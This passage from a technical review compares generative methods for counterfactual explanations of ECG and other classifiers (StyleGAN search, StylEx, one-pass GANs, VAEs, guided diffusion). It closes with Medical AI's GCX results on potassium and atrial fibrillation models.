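Only the first bracket comes from the search, while the second comes from the generator's imperfect copying of the recording. x₀ is therefore the fair baseline for judging the search, because it comes from the same generator as the counterfactual.

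The share of the rise due to copying depends on whether the rise is measured in probability or in logits, because probabilities are compressed near 0 and 1. For Goldwasser and Hooker's handwritten 6, copying accounted for about a fifth of the rise in probability but 29% of the rise in the logit.

The same problem affects measurements of the waveform. Jang and colleagues report that the average P wave height falls from 0.09 mV in the original ECGs to 0.04 mV in CoFE's counterfactuals. They don't report the height in the reconstructions, which readers would need to work out how much of the fall came from the search. If the encoder and generator had already reduced the height to 0.07 mV, two-fifths of the fall would have nothing to do with the search.

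A bad reconstruction is still a problem when x₀ is the baseline. If the classifier outputs a probability of 0.95 for a recording and 0.30 for its reconstruction, the search explains the classifier's response to a different ECG. A program should show the outputs for x, x₀ and x_N together, and reject the recording if the first two differ by more than a set amount. However, the recordings that the generator reconstructs badly are often the unusual ones, so a study that leaves them out may make the method look better than it is.

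Refining the code for each recording can rescue some of these cases. The loss can include the prediction as well as the signal:

‖x − G(w)‖² + β(f(G(w)) − f(x))²

The weight β should be small. If it is large, the program may match the prediction through an unrelated change in the signal and hide the problem it was meant to solve.

Another approach is to keep the original recording and add only the difference that the search produced:

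x′ = x + G(w_N) − G(w₀)

Adding the change in the generator's output to the original recording preserves the patient's own noise and any details that the generator missed. This works best when waves change in height but stay in place. Suppose the generator draws a 1 mV QRS complex as 0.9 mV and the search moves it by 100 ms. The sum contains a 0.9 mV complex in the new position and a 0.1 mV remnant in the old one, which a cardiologist could mistake for a P wave. The program also has to run f again on the sum, x′, because f has not yet processed that signal.

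*Morphometric Explanations for Deep Learning Based Neuroimaging Classifiers* uses a GAN to predict how far each part of a brain scan should move, then applies that displacement to the original scan instead of generating a new one. The fine detail therefore comes from the patient's own scan. An equivalent for ECGs could change intervals and rhythm by stretching or compressing the time axis. It would need a separate way to change amplitudes, for example to flatten a P wave, because moving voltages in time does not change their size.

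### StylEx: training the generator with the classifier

All these remedies treat the generator as fixed. If it never learned a detail that the classifier uses, no search will recover that detail. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with StylEx, an image method that includes the classifier in the generator's training.

StylEx trains the generator, discriminator and encoder together, while the classifier f stays fixed. For each training image x, the generator receives the code E(x) and the classifier's output f(x), and returns a reconstruction x′. The training loss has four parts:

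L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

L_adv is the usual GAN loss, and L_reg is StyleGAN2's penalty for uneven steps in latent space. L_rec adds up the absolute differences between x and x′, a measure of how different they look, and the difference between their codes. The new part is L_cls, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's outputs for the reconstruction and the original:

L_cls = Σ_c f_c(x′) log[f_c(x′)/f_c(x)]

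The sum runs over the classes c. If the classifier gives an original a 0.9 probability of disease and its reconstruction 0.5, L_cls is 0.51. If the reconstruction gets 0.88, L_cls is only 0.002. Omitting a detail that covers a few pixels hardly affects L_rec, but if the omission changes the diagnosis, L_cls rises sharply and the generator has to learn the detail. L_cls also reduces the reconstruction problem, because it penalizes reconstructions that change the prediction.

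#### Finding the coordinates that matter

StylEx also searches in a different place. CoFE changes w, from which every layer of the generator derives its scales. StylEx changes the scales themselves, one at a time. Each scale, or style coordinate, controls how strongly one feature map enters a layer, so changing it often affects a single visible feature. A procedure called AttFind looks for the coordinates with the most influence on the classifier:

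1. Take a set of images that the classifier does not assign to the target class.
2. For each image, raise and lower every style coordinate in turn and record the change in the target logit.
3. Average the changes over the images. Discard any coordinate that raises the logit in both directions.
4. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
5. Remove the images for which this one change had a large effect, and repeat with the rest until no images remain or the list is long enough.

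The result is a ranked list of features for the classifier as a whole. To explain one image, StylEx can try each listed coordinate separately and show those with the largest effect on that image. If no single coordinate changes the classification, StylEx adds coordinates one by one, choosing the most influential each time, until the classification changes.

Separate changes are easier to interpret than the single combined change from a latent search. In the worked ECG example, the P wave and the rhythm changed together, so a user could not tell from the final signal whether either change alone would have been enough to change the classifier's output. With AttFind, the user could test them separately if the generator had a coordinate for each.

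Lang and colleagues tested whether people could recognize the features. Participants watched animations of a coordinate changing and were asked to pick out another animation of the same coordinate. They were right 92% to 98% of the time in four tests. When other participants described the top coordinate for a classifier of perceived age, all of them used the word "glasses". This is useful to know because it shows that the classifier responds to a feature that doesn't affect a person's actual age.

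#### With and without the classifier

Lang and colleagues also ran AttFind on StyleGAN2 generators trained without the classifier, to test the effect of including it. They counted how many of 1,000 images they could move to another class by changing up to ten coordinates.

| Classifier | Generator trained without the classifier | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
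| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Eye disease in retinal photographs | 0.0% | 100% |

For faces, the classifier made almost no difference, because even an ordinary generator has to learn about glasses and skin texture to produce convincing portraits. The classifier was essential for retinal photographs, where the signs of disease are small and the ordinary generator produced only healthy retinas. The score for cats and dogs was low because the two animals differ in so many ways that ten changes are too few. With 40 changes, StylEx switched the class of 94% of the images.

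CoFE's generator was trained without the ECG model, so it corresponds to the middle column. Such a generator is unlikely to lose a tall T wave, but it could more easily lose small P waves or slight notches in the QRS complex, which are closer to the retinal case. This is only an analogy, but it suggests checking whether the model's predictions for reconstructions of abnormal ECGs are regularly closer to normal than its predictions for the originals. If they are, the generator is probably losing details that the model uses.

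Training with the classifier also has disadvantages. A StylEx generator is specific to one classifier, so a hospital that updates its ECG model might have to retrain the generator, whereas CoFE's can serve many models. The generator could also lower L_cls by learning faint patterns that influence the classifier but mean nothing to a doctor. The discriminator discourages patterns that look artificial, but it may miss very faint ones.

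#### Chest X-rays

*CheXplaining in Style* (Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues, 2022) adapted StylEx to chest X-rays, with separate training for an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, and partial collapse of a lung. AttFind was slow because a generator for 256-by-256-pixel images has 3,040 style coordinates, and trying each in both directions on 600 images requires about 3.6 million edited images.

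Their alternative, EigenFind, uses principal component analysis to reduce the coordinates to a few main directions and tests only eight of them. This cut the search time from 12 hours to 5 minutes. EigenFind could move 91% to 95% of images to the other class, almost as many as AttFind (94% to 96%). However, each direction changes many coordinates at once, so one edit may combine several features.

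Radiologists at the team's hospital listed the usual signs of each condition, then looked for them in ten healthy X-rays that the program had edited along the three most influential directions. They found most of the main signs. The test was small, and people who have just written down a list of signs are more likely to see them.

One counterfactual for an enlarged heart contained a pacemaker that was not in the original. A pacemaker does not enlarge the heart, but patients who have one often have heart disease, and the classifier had learned the association. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a review, describes later work that used StylEx to suggest hypotheses from retinal photographs, photographs of the outer eye and chest X-rays. It cautions that the method was not designed to infer causality.

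## Choosing another kind of generator

In everyday use, a StyleGAN with a latent search needs a new search for every recording, and the encoder that supplies the starting code may lose details that the ECG model uses. Other generators avoid one or both problems. Some networks learn to output a counterfactual without a search. A variational autoencoder has an encoder built in, and a diffusion model can start from the recording itself with noise added. Much of the evidence for these alternatives comes from single heartbeats, movement data and medical images, and may not apply to a ten-second ECG.

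### Networks that produce the counterfactual in one pass

A latent search solves a similar problem again for each patient. The alternative is to train a generator to change recordings so that the ECG model assigns them to the target class. During training, the fixed ECG model classifies the generator's changed recordings, and the program adjusts the generator's weights so that more of these recordings reach the target class. The trained generator can then produce a counterfactual for a new recording in a single pass.

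Nemirovsky, Thiebaut and colleagues (2021), in *CounteRGAN*, use a GAN whose generator returns only the change to the input, called the residual:

x′ = x + G(x)

The generator's weights minimize

E[log(1 − D(x′))] + E[log(1 − f_t(x′))] + α‖G(x)‖₁ + β‖G(x)‖₂²

where D is the discriminator and f_t is the classifier's probability for the target class t. The first term rewards realistic results, the second rewards results that reach the target, and the other two keep the change small. With the first term alone, the generator would learn to change nothing, because the original is already realistic.

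Returning a residual also helps with a common failure of GANs called mode collapse, in which the output hardly depends on the input. When Nemirovsky and colleagues trained an ordinary GAN to turn handwritten digits into a 4, it produced the same 4 whatever digit it was given. Such an image has the right class but explains nothing about the original digit.

CounteRGAN took 13 milliseconds per digit, compared with 4.1 seconds for gradient descent on the pixels and 5.4 seconds for a search guided by typical examples of the target class. The team measured realism by the error of an autoencoder trained on real digits. The error was 3.95 for CounteRGAN, about 4.6 for the other two methods, and 3.89 for real test digits. However, CounteRGAN changed the pixels almost four times as much in total as gradient descent.

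A second version works without the classifier's gradients, which a hospital might not have for commercial ECG software. It gives each real example a weight equal to the classifier's score for the target class. An example that scores 0.9 then counts nine times as much as one that scores 0.1, so the discriminator learns to treat signals from the target class as the real ones. Nemirovsky and colleagues prove that, under ideal training, the generator's outputs follow the distribution

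p(x) ∝ f_t(x) · p_real(x)

This could be a problem for rare diagnoses. Suppose that 5% of recordings score 0.95 for atrial fibrillation and the other 95% score 0.05. Both groups have the same total weight, 0.05 × 0.95, so half of the ideal generator's outputs would still score only 0.05. On the digits, this version raised the target probability by 0.85 on average, about twice as much as the two searches did without gradients. But its images had a higher reconstruction error, at 4.37 compared with 3.94 and 3.58.

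#### A recurrent GAN for heartbeats

Nemirovsky and colleagues tested CounteRGAN only on images and tabular data. In *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues (2021) built a similar generator for time series. It uses recurrent networks, which read a signal one sample at a time and retain information about earlier samples. At each sample, the generator receives the voltage, random noise, the classifier's current prediction and the target prediction, and returns the change to that voltage. Because the target is an input, one trained generator can be used for several targets.

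The discriminator also rates each sample in the signal separately, which gives the generator feedback on where a heartbeat looks wrong. A cycle-consistency penalty also trains the generator to recover the original from the counterfactual and the two predictions in reverse order. If the first change erased something particular to the original heartbeat, the generator could not restore it, so the penalty favours changes that concern only the target.

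The team used 5,000 heartbeats from one patient with severe heart failure, 4,500 of them for training. Each heartbeat had 140 samples, and the classifier separated normal from abnormal beats with 99% accuracy. The comparison method was CFProto, a search that pulls each counterfactual towards a typical example of the target class. The table gives the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much two sets of signals differ and is zero when their distributions match.

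| Comparison | CFProto | Recurrent GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals and real beats, all classes together | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| Counterfactuals classified as normal and real normal beats | 0.22 | 0.096 |
| Counterfactuals classified as abnormal and real abnormal beats | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Average size of the change (L1 distance) | 0.45 | 0.57 |

CFProto has the better score in the first row because it barely alters the heartbeats, so the resulting set still resembles the original. The next two rows show that its counterfactuals look less like the class the classifier assigns them to, and Van Looveren and colleagues observe that its changes often resemble adversarial perturbations. A plausibility test should therefore compare counterfactuals with real signals of the target class, not with the whole dataset.

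These results are weak evidence about other patients, since every heartbeat came from the same person. The team had also cut out each beat and stretched it to a standard length, so the generator had no rhythm to change.

#### Changing fewer values

The recurrent GAN changes every sample, at least slightly. SPARCE, from Lang, Ilg and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sparse Counterfactual Explanations For Multivariate Time Series* (a different team from the one behind StylEx), aims to leave most of a multichannel signal untouched. Its generator computes two numbers, a and b, for each value in the signal, and the change is

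δ = max(0, a) − max(0, b)

If a and b are both negative, the change is exactly zero. An ordinary output layer hardly ever outputs exactly zero.

The training loss has five parts. Three reward realism, the target class and a small total change. The other two penalize the number of changed values and jumps between the changes at consecutive time steps. Gradient descent can't easily reduce the number of changed values, because shrinking a change slightly doesn't alter the count. Consistent with this, removing both of these penalties raised the share of changed values from 27% to 32% in one dataset and made no difference in another. Lang and colleagues conclude that the output layer is responsible for most of the sparsity.

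SPARCE changed 27% of the values in recordings of arm movements during ball catching, 22% in phone sensor readings from people walking and jogging, and 30% in synthetic data. The ball catchers were healthy people and patients with autism or ataxia (a disorder of coordination). A recurrent version of CounteRGAN changed every value in all three datasets, and both methods nearly always reached the target class. In the ball-catching data, SPARCE also kept the distances between body parts closer to those in real recordings.

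On an ECG, SPARCE could violate the equations that relate the limb leads by changing one of these leads without changing the others. Editing eight leads and calculating the other four would avoid this, but the sparsity would then apply only to the eight edited leads.

#### Learning from the classifier's answers

Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning*, use reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and receives rewards. Their method needs only the classifier's predicted class, so it could explain a commercial model whose inner workings are secret. Training works as follows:

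1. An autoencoder, trained beforehand, compresses a time series into a code of 8 to 64 numbers.
2. A network called the actor receives the code, the predicted class and the target class, and returns a new code.
3. The decoder turns the new code into a time series, and the classifier labels it. The reward is 1 if the label matches the target and 0 otherwise.
4. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward from the actor's inputs and output.
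5. The program adjusts the actor to raise the critic's prediction while keeping the new series close to the original.

The critic is necessary because a reward of 0 or 1 has no useful gradient. A failed attempt gets a reward of 0 however close it came, whereas the critic's prediction rises gradually as the code improves.

The team used 13 single-channel datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection for time-series classification. On average, about 95% of the new method's counterfactuals reached the target. Some competing methods reached nearly 100% on many datasets but fell below 70% on others, and Glacier, which searches an autoencoder's latent space for each input, failed completely on some. Three outlier detectors generally gave the new method's counterfactuals low scores, meaning they resembled the training data. However, the new method changed the original series more than methods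 that edit the signal directly.

Only two of the 13 datasets, ECG200 and TwoLeadECG, contain ECGs, and their series are very short. The longest series has 2,709 samples, slightly more than one lead of a ten-second ECG, but it represents the outline of a hand. Li and colleagues found small irregular distortions in the counterfactuals for recorded arm movements, which they attribute partly to the autoencoder.

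### The price of speed

A fast generator saves time only if there are enough recordings to make up for the time spent training it. Lang and colleagues added up the time to train SPARCE and explain the whole test set. On the ball-catching data, this took 398 seconds, while a separate search for each input took 693. In 398 seconds, the search would have covered about 57% of the test set. On the synthetic data, SPARCE took 21,138 seconds and the search only 1,755, so the test set would have had to be about twelve times as large for SPARCE to save time. However, the search mostly failed to reach the target on that data. Li and colleagues report a similar pattern, with searches faster on small datasets and their own method fastest on the largest.

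A larger drawback of one-pass generators is that they need retraining whenever the classifier is updated. Each generator learns how one particular classifier responds, so if a hospital retrains its ECG model, the old generator will keep making the changes that worked on the old model. Many of the resulting counterfactuals may still be valid, because both versions probably respond to obvious signs such as missing P waves. This makes the problem easy to overlook, but the counterfactuals cannot reveal anything that only the new model has learned. With policy learning, only the actor and critic need retraining, and the autoencoder can be kept. CoFE's generator and encoder can both stay as they are.

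A search can also continue until the classifier's output reaches 0.75, but a one-pass method returns a single answer, which may fall short of the target or go far beyond it. Multiplying the residual by numbers between 0 and 1 would give a series of intermediate signals. This works if a T wave grows in place but fails if a QRS complex moves, for the same reason that averaging two recordings fails.

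Combining the approaches could address these weaknesses. A program could encode the output of a one-pass generator and start a short latent search from the resulting code. The search would correct failures and adapt to small changes in the classifier.

### Variational autoencoders

An ordinary autoencoder can scatter its codes unevenly, leaving gaps where the decoder has never had to produce a sensible signal. A search that enters one of these gaps may return nonsense. A variational autoencoder (VAE) reduces the risk by having the encoder return a range for each latent number, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. During training, the decoder receives a random value from that range:

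z = μ + σε

where ε comes from a standard normal distribution. Nearby codes must therefore decode to similar signals. The loss is

L = reconstruction error + β Σₖ ½(μₖ² + σₖ² − log σₖ² − 1)

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the encoder's ranges and a standard normal distribution. It is zero if every μ is 0 and every σ is 1, but then the code contains no information about the recording. Storing one number precisely, with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, adds 3.8 nats to the sum (a nat is 1.44 bits).

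The two parts of the loss work against each other. Reconstruction is most accurate when each recording has its own narrow range of codes, but the KL term pulls all the ranges towards the same wide one. Increasing β makes the latent space smoother and easier to search, with fewer gaps, but the decoder's signals become less sharp and lose fine detail.

When a VAE loses detail, the result is often blur. If the latent code leaves the position of a QRS complex uncertain, the reconstruction with the smallest expected squared error is an average over the possible positions. A GAN's discriminator would easily classify this averaged signal as fake, but a VAE has no discriminator to penalize it.

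#### How much detail an ECG needs

In *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) measured this conflict on more than a million ECGs from a Boston hospital. They reduced each recording to a 1.2-second median beat with eight leads. Their loss replaces the KL term with β|KL − C|, where C is the target amount of information in the code. C starts at zero and rises during training, so the network learns the most important features first and finer ones later.

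The team then trained a linear model and a small neural network to predict each patient's age from the latent code. In the table, the reconstruction error is the median across recordings and the age errors are averages.

| Capacity of the code (nats) | Latent numbers in use | Reconstruction error (mV) | Age error, linear model (years) | Age error, neural network (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 | 0.014 | 10.85 | 9.71 |
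| 50 | 23 | 0.011 | 10.49 | 9.29 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.010 | 10.17 | 8.93 |
| 200 | 51 | 0.007 | 10.07 | 8.52 |
| 250, with 2.2 million Brazilian ECGs added | 80 | 0.006 | 10.04 | 8.38 |

More capacity helped both models, but the neural network was always more accurate. Patlatzoglou and colleagues take this difference as evidence of entanglement, because a linear model can only add up the separate effects of the latent numbers. But the difference could also arise if a single well-separated feature changed quickly in youth and slowly in old age, since a linear model can't capture that either.

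A further comparison matters more for counterfactuals because it shows that an excellent reconstruction score does not guarantee that a VAE has kept what the ECG model uses. A network trained on the original median beats predicted age with an error of 7.60 years, while one with the same design trained on the 250-nat VAE's reconstructions had an error of 8.33 years. Yet the reconstructions differed from the originals by only 0.006 mV and correlated with them almost perfectly. Networks trained on original beats also did about 9% worse on average across age, sex and five-year mortality when given reconstructions. Patlatzoglou and colleagues suggest that the missing details include pacemaker spikes and faint, fast activity from muscles.

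They also trained a second VAE, called SCAN, which converts a label such as age into a range of latent codes. The first VAE's decoder can then generate typical heartbeats for a 40-year-old or an 80-year-old. The PR interval lengthened and the QRS complex became smaller with age. These heartbeats show how ECGs vary in a population, but they are not counterfactual explanations of an existing ECG model, because no such model is used to generate them. The combined system, VAE-SCAN, can also predict age from an ECG, but its error of 10.76 years was larger than the linear model's.

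Patlatzoglou and colleagues chose single beats because VAEs have difficulty with ten-second recordings. The beats do not fall at fixed positions, and latent numbers that describe patterns across several beats are hard to interpret. The sudden cardiac death study mentioned earlier also applied an autoencoder to single heartbeats. Using single beats rules out most questions about rhythm. It barely affected age prediction, where the error rose from 7.50 to 7.60 years. For five-year mortality, however, the area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.87 to 0.84.

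#### GenFacts: radar gestures and handwriting

*GenFacts* (Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2025) combines a VAE with a latent search. It adds two terms to the usual two in the VAE's loss. The first keeps the classifier's output the same for the original and the reconstruction, much as in StylEx. The second pulls codes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. Both terms make the search easier, but the first ties the VAE to one classifier.

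The search adjusts a code z of 40 numbers to minimize

L(z) = −log p + 0.5‖G(z) − x‖² + 0.001‖z‖²

where G is the decoder and p is the target class's probability for G(z). The last term favours codes near zero, the centre of the latent space, where typical signals lie. Unlike CoFE, GenFacts does not start from the code of the original. It starts from the average code of the nearest examples of the target class, which made the search faster and more successful. For an ECG, this would mean starting from a blend of other patients' hearts and relying on the second term to bring back the patient's own features.

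The main test used radar recordings of five hand gestures, such as a push or a swipe to the right. Seifi and colleagues counted a counterfactual as plausible if it passed an outlier detector and lay close enough to the training data. All GenFacts counterfactuals reached the target class, and 87.5% were plausible. The paper's headline gain of 18.7% is the difference in percentage points from CoMTE, which scored 68.8%. The best competitor, Multi-SpaCE, scored 71.9%, so GenFacts led it by 15.6 points. Every plausibility score in the paper is a multiple of 1/32. If the test covered only 32 counterfactuals, the lead over Multi-SpaCE amounts to five of them.

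In a separate study, five people judged counterfactuals for diagonal swipes that the classifier might confuse with horizontal or vertical ones. They labelled a counterfactual interpretable if it clearly showed how to correct the movement. GenFacts scored 90.4%, CoMTE 38.6% and Multi-SpaCE 5.5%. Most of Multi-SpaCE's counterfactuals had counted as plausible under an outlier detector, so passing that test evidently doesn't guarantee that people can make sense of a signal.

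GenFacts is easier to understand on handwriting than on radar signals or ECGs, which few people can interpret. In one example, the classifier mistook a handwritten *h* for a *w*. GenFacts smoothly altered the pen's path until the classifier recognized an *h*, and anyone who can read can judge the result.

#### Brain recordings and the edges of a window

*Explaining Deep EEG Emotion Classifiers with Central Counterfactuals* (Inserra, Chalmeti and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to electroencephalograms (EEGs), which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The data came from 23 people who watched 18 emotional video clips while wearing a 14-electrode headset. One classifier predicted arousal (how excited the viewer felt) and another predicted valence (how pleasant the feeling was). The team trained each classifier together with its decoder, so the method cannot explain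 a classifier that already exists.

The search favours codes near the centre of the target class, to show a typical example rather than a borderline one. The team decoded each result into an EEG and ran the classifier on it again. The classifier still assigned the target class in 67.3% of cases for arousal and 88.8% for valence, compared with 24.4% and 48.6% for a basic search. The full method also included extra refinement, so the preference for typical codes may not explain all of the improvement. The reconstructions captured about 47% of the variation in the signal, which is poor by ECG standards.

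Even so, the counterfactuals exposed a probable flaw in the classifiers. The classifiers take six-second windows as input, and Inserra and colleagues found that changes to the first and last 250 ms alone were enough to preserve all 202 of the changed predictions they tested. There is no obvious reason for an emotion to show at the points where a program cut the recording. The classifiers' design may be responsible, because they summarize each window with the final states of a forward and a backward pass, each of which ends at an edge. The same test would be worth running on ECG models that use fixed windows.

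### Diffusion models guided by a classifier

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training starts with real examples and mixes in more and more noise over a series of steps, often 1,000. At step t, the mixture is

xₜ = √āₜ · x₀ + √(1 − āₜ) · ε

where x₀ is the original, ε is random noise, and āₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0. A network learns to undo each step. Starting from pure noise, it can then produce a new example by removing a little noise at a time.

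To make a counterfactual, the program also pushes each step towards the target class. *DocVCE*, which explains classifiers of document images, describes two ways of doing this (*DocVCE* (2025)). In classifier guidance, the denoising network proposes an average result μ for the next step, and the program shifts it by the classifier's gradient:

μ̃ = μ + sΣ∇log p(y | xₜ)

Here Σ is the variance of the step and s sets the strength of the push. In classifier-free guidance, the diffusion model learns the classes itself, and the push is based on the difference between its predictions with and without the class label. This is less suitable for explaining an ECG classifier, because the push comes from the training labels and not from the classifier being explained.

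In classifier guidance, an ordinary classifier gives unreliable gradients for noisy signals because it was trained only on clean ones. DiME addresses this by estimating a clean image at every step and applying the classifier to that estimate. According to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), this takes around 1,800 steps for each counterfactual.

#### Retinal images

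Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, used a faster method that needs only one denoising run. They trained a diffusion model on about 49,500 retinal photographs and used it to add or remove signs of diabetic retinopathy. To keep the patient's blood vessels in place, they started halfway through the noise schedule and penalized distance from the original photograph.

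Gradients from the ordinary disease classifier were often too weak to add visible damage to a healthy retina, so the team trained a second classifier to resist adversarial perturbations. Its gradients produced clear, realistic lesions, but its balanced accuracy (the average across classes) was lower, at 74% compared with 81% for the ordinary classifier. Cone projection combines the two by keeping the second classifier's gradient within a set angle of the ordinary classifier's, so that changes to the image stay close to what the ordinary classifier responds to.

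Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers, at least two of whom co-wrote the paper, then tried to spot the generated photograph among three. They succeeded 36.3% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. They spotted images from an earlier method, which edits pixels directly, more than 80% of the time. For cross-sectional scans of the retina, experts recognized the diffusion counterfactuals more often than chance.

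Five ophthalmologists also graded 20 real photographs and 20 counterfactuals as healthy or diseased. They agreed with the intended label for 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the counterfactuals. The test favoured the method because the team had chosen only counterfactuals that more than five participants had previously taken for real. It was also too small to rule out a substantial difference between the two rates.

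With a strong distance penalty, the program could add enough lesions to make a healthy retina look diseased, but it left traces of lesions when making a diseased retina look healthy. With a weak penalty, it removed those traces but also altered the blood vessels. An ECG method might likewise need different settings for adding signs of disease and removing them.

The second classifier supplies much of the detail in these images, so a lesion in the counterfactual may reflect what that classifier learned. This weakens the images as explanations, and the realism tests could not detect it. Ilanchezian and colleagues also found that the diffusion model removed lesions even with the weak guidance of the ordinary classifier, perhaps because it tends to smooth them away by itself. They recommend the images mainly for teaching and for informing patients, where this weakness matters less.

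#### What would change for an ECG

Starting halfway would preserve some parts of an ECG better than others. At step 500 of a common 1,000-step schedule, the original has a weight of about 0.28 and the noise 0.96. If the voltages are scaled so that 0.2 mV equals 1, a 1 mV QRS complex has a height of 1.4 in the mixture and a 0.1 mV P wave only 0.14. The timing of the beats would largely survive, but the model would have to regenerate the P waves almost entirely, with or without a classifier. Starting with more noise would allow the rhythm to change but lose more of the patient's own ECG.

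A fair baseline is therefore a run with the same noise and no guidance. It does the job that the reconstruction does in CoFE.

Speed is another obstacle. The retinal method took 1.14 minutes per image on a professional graphics card, or about 19 hours for 1,000 images. An ECG with 30,000 voltages might take less time, since it has a fifth as many numbers as one of these photographs. *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) shortens the process by progressive distillation, which trains a new model to cover several denoising steps in one. The method explains classifiers of network traffic represented as a table of features.

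Researchers have also applied guided diffusion to time series, though sometimes with a different meaning of "counterfactual". *Counterfactual Probabilistic Diffusion with Expert Models* (2025) predicts how a quantity would develop under different conditions. It guides the diffusion model with forecasts and experts' equations for the system, rather than with a classifier that needs explaining. It shows that a diffusion model can produce time series while following outside guidance, which an ECG version would also need to do.

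### Matching the generator to the task

A StyleGAN remains the most practical choice for questions about rhythm in a 12-lead ECG, because it can generate the whole recording and Jang and Jo supply a trained model. A VAE suits questions about the shape of a single beat, as long as the ECG model gives nearly the same output for the reconstructions as for the originals. One-pass networks make sense when the same unchanged ECG model will process many thousands of recordings. Diffusion is worth the effort when realism matters more than time, but using it to explain ECG models would first require running the unguided baseline and testing whether diffusion can change the rhythm.

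The training data in the table are what each study used, not the minimum that the method needs.

| Generator | Sharpness | Encoding a real signal | Speed for a new signal | Training data | Signals produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN with latent search (CoFE) | Sharp, but may lose small waves | Needs a separate encoder or a fit to each recording | Many gradient steps | 300,000 ECGs | Whole 12-lead recordings |
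| One-pass GAN (CounteRGAN, recurrent GAN, SPARCE) | Can keep the original's detail, since it adds a change to it | No code needed | One pass; 13 ms for CounteRGAN on digits | 4,500 heartbeats for the recurrent GAN | Single heartbeats, short movement recordings |
| Policy learning | Limited by its autoencoder | Built-in encoder | One pass, in milliseconds | 20 to 3,636 series per dataset | Single heartbeats, other single-channel series |
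| VAE (GenFacts, VAE-SCAN) | Smooth, with fine detail missing | Built-in encoder | Many gradient steps for GenFacts | About 6,800 gestures; over 3 million ECGs for the largest VAE | Gestures, pen strokes, single median beats |
| Guided diffusion | Very sharp in retinal photographs | Adds noise to the original | About a minute per image | About 49,500 photographs | Whole images |

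## What generated ECGs have shown about ECG models

Most published results from generated counterfactual ECGs come from one company, Medical AI in Seoul. Its researchers introduced GCX in 2024, CoFE in 2025 and ExECG in 2026, and tested them mainly on models that detect atrial fibrillation or estimate blood potassium. The counterfactuals largely match the textbook signs of atrial fibrillation and abnormal potassium levels. The papers leave out several details needed to judge how much the counterfactuals reveal about the models.

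### Six models with a known answer

Nobody knows in advance which features a potassium model uses, so its counterfactuals can't be checked against a known answer. Jang and colleagues therefore first tested GCX on six simpler models. Each predicts one measurement from lead II: the height of the P, R or T wave (the R wave is the upward spike of the QRS complex), the PR interval, the RR interval, or the standard deviation of the RR intervals. If a model that measures T-wave height predicts a higher value for the counterfactual than for the original ECG, the counterfactual's T wave should be taller. If it isn't, there is a fault in the model, the generator or the search.

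They then applied GCX to a potassium model and an atrial fibrillation classifier. All eight models are ResNets, a common type of convolutional network. The data came from PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV. PTB-XL has 21,799 ECGs from 18,869 patients, and 1,514 of the ECGs (about 7%) show atrial fibrillation. The MIMIC-IV set has 238,262 ECGs from 104,804 patients, with an average potassium level of 4.30 mmol/L. The level was below 3.5 mmol/L for 16,964 of these ECGs and above 5.5 mmol/L for 14,101.

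| What the model predicts | When the prediction rises | When the prediction falls |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the P, R or T wave | Taller wave | Lower wave |
| PR interval | Longer interval | Shorter interval |
| RR interval | Beats further apart | Beats closer together |
| Variability of RR intervals | Less regular rhythm | More regular rhythm |
| Potassium | Taller T wave, longer PR interval, wider QRS complex | Lower T wave, taller P wave, ST depression, prominent U wave |
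| Atrial fibrillation | P waves disappear, rhythm becomes irregular | Distinct P waves, regular rhythm |

The first four rows show that GCX can find the right feature when that feature is already known. The two rows on RR intervals are the most useful, because a saliency map cannot show a change in rhythm.

However, the main text of the GCX preprint describes only the change in each model's own feature. A counterfactual for the T-wave model should have a taller T wave, but it should also leave unrelated features alone. Otherwise, a user with a less familiar model could not tell which of the changed features matters. A fuller test would measure all six features in the counterfactuals for all six models. Some side effects would be normal, since the PR interval tends to shorten as the heart speeds up, but a taller P wave in every T-wave counterfactual would suggest that the generator entangles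 the two features.

The other eleven leads could provide a similar check. All six measurements come from lead II, but a generator that keeps the leads consistent will usually change the others too. If the T wave also grows in lead V3, the model may have learned to use V3 as well, or the generator may always change the two leads together.

#### The statistical comparison

Jang and colleagues measured the features of each original ECG and its counterfactuals, then compared them with paired t-tests. A paired test uses the change d within each pair and calculates

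t = d̄ / (s/√n)

where d̄ is the average change, s is the standard deviation of the changes and n is the number of pairs. Every feature they tested changed significantly, with a threshold of p < 0.05. The main text does not give the number of pairs, and it leaves the sizes of the changes to a supplement.

A proprietary program measured the features, which Jang and colleagues acknowledge limits reproducibility. The same program may also have supplied the training labels for the six models, though the main text doesn't specify this. If it did, any quirk in how it measures a P wave would affect both the models and the test of their counterfactuals, and another program might find smaller changes.

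### Potassium and atrial fibrillation

For the potassium model, GCX changed different features when raising the predicted potassium than when lowering it, as the table shows. In the counterfactuals with higher predicted potassium, the P waves also became flatter, though the abstract calls them still discernible. In those with lower predicted potassium, the ST segment (the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave) fell below its normal level.

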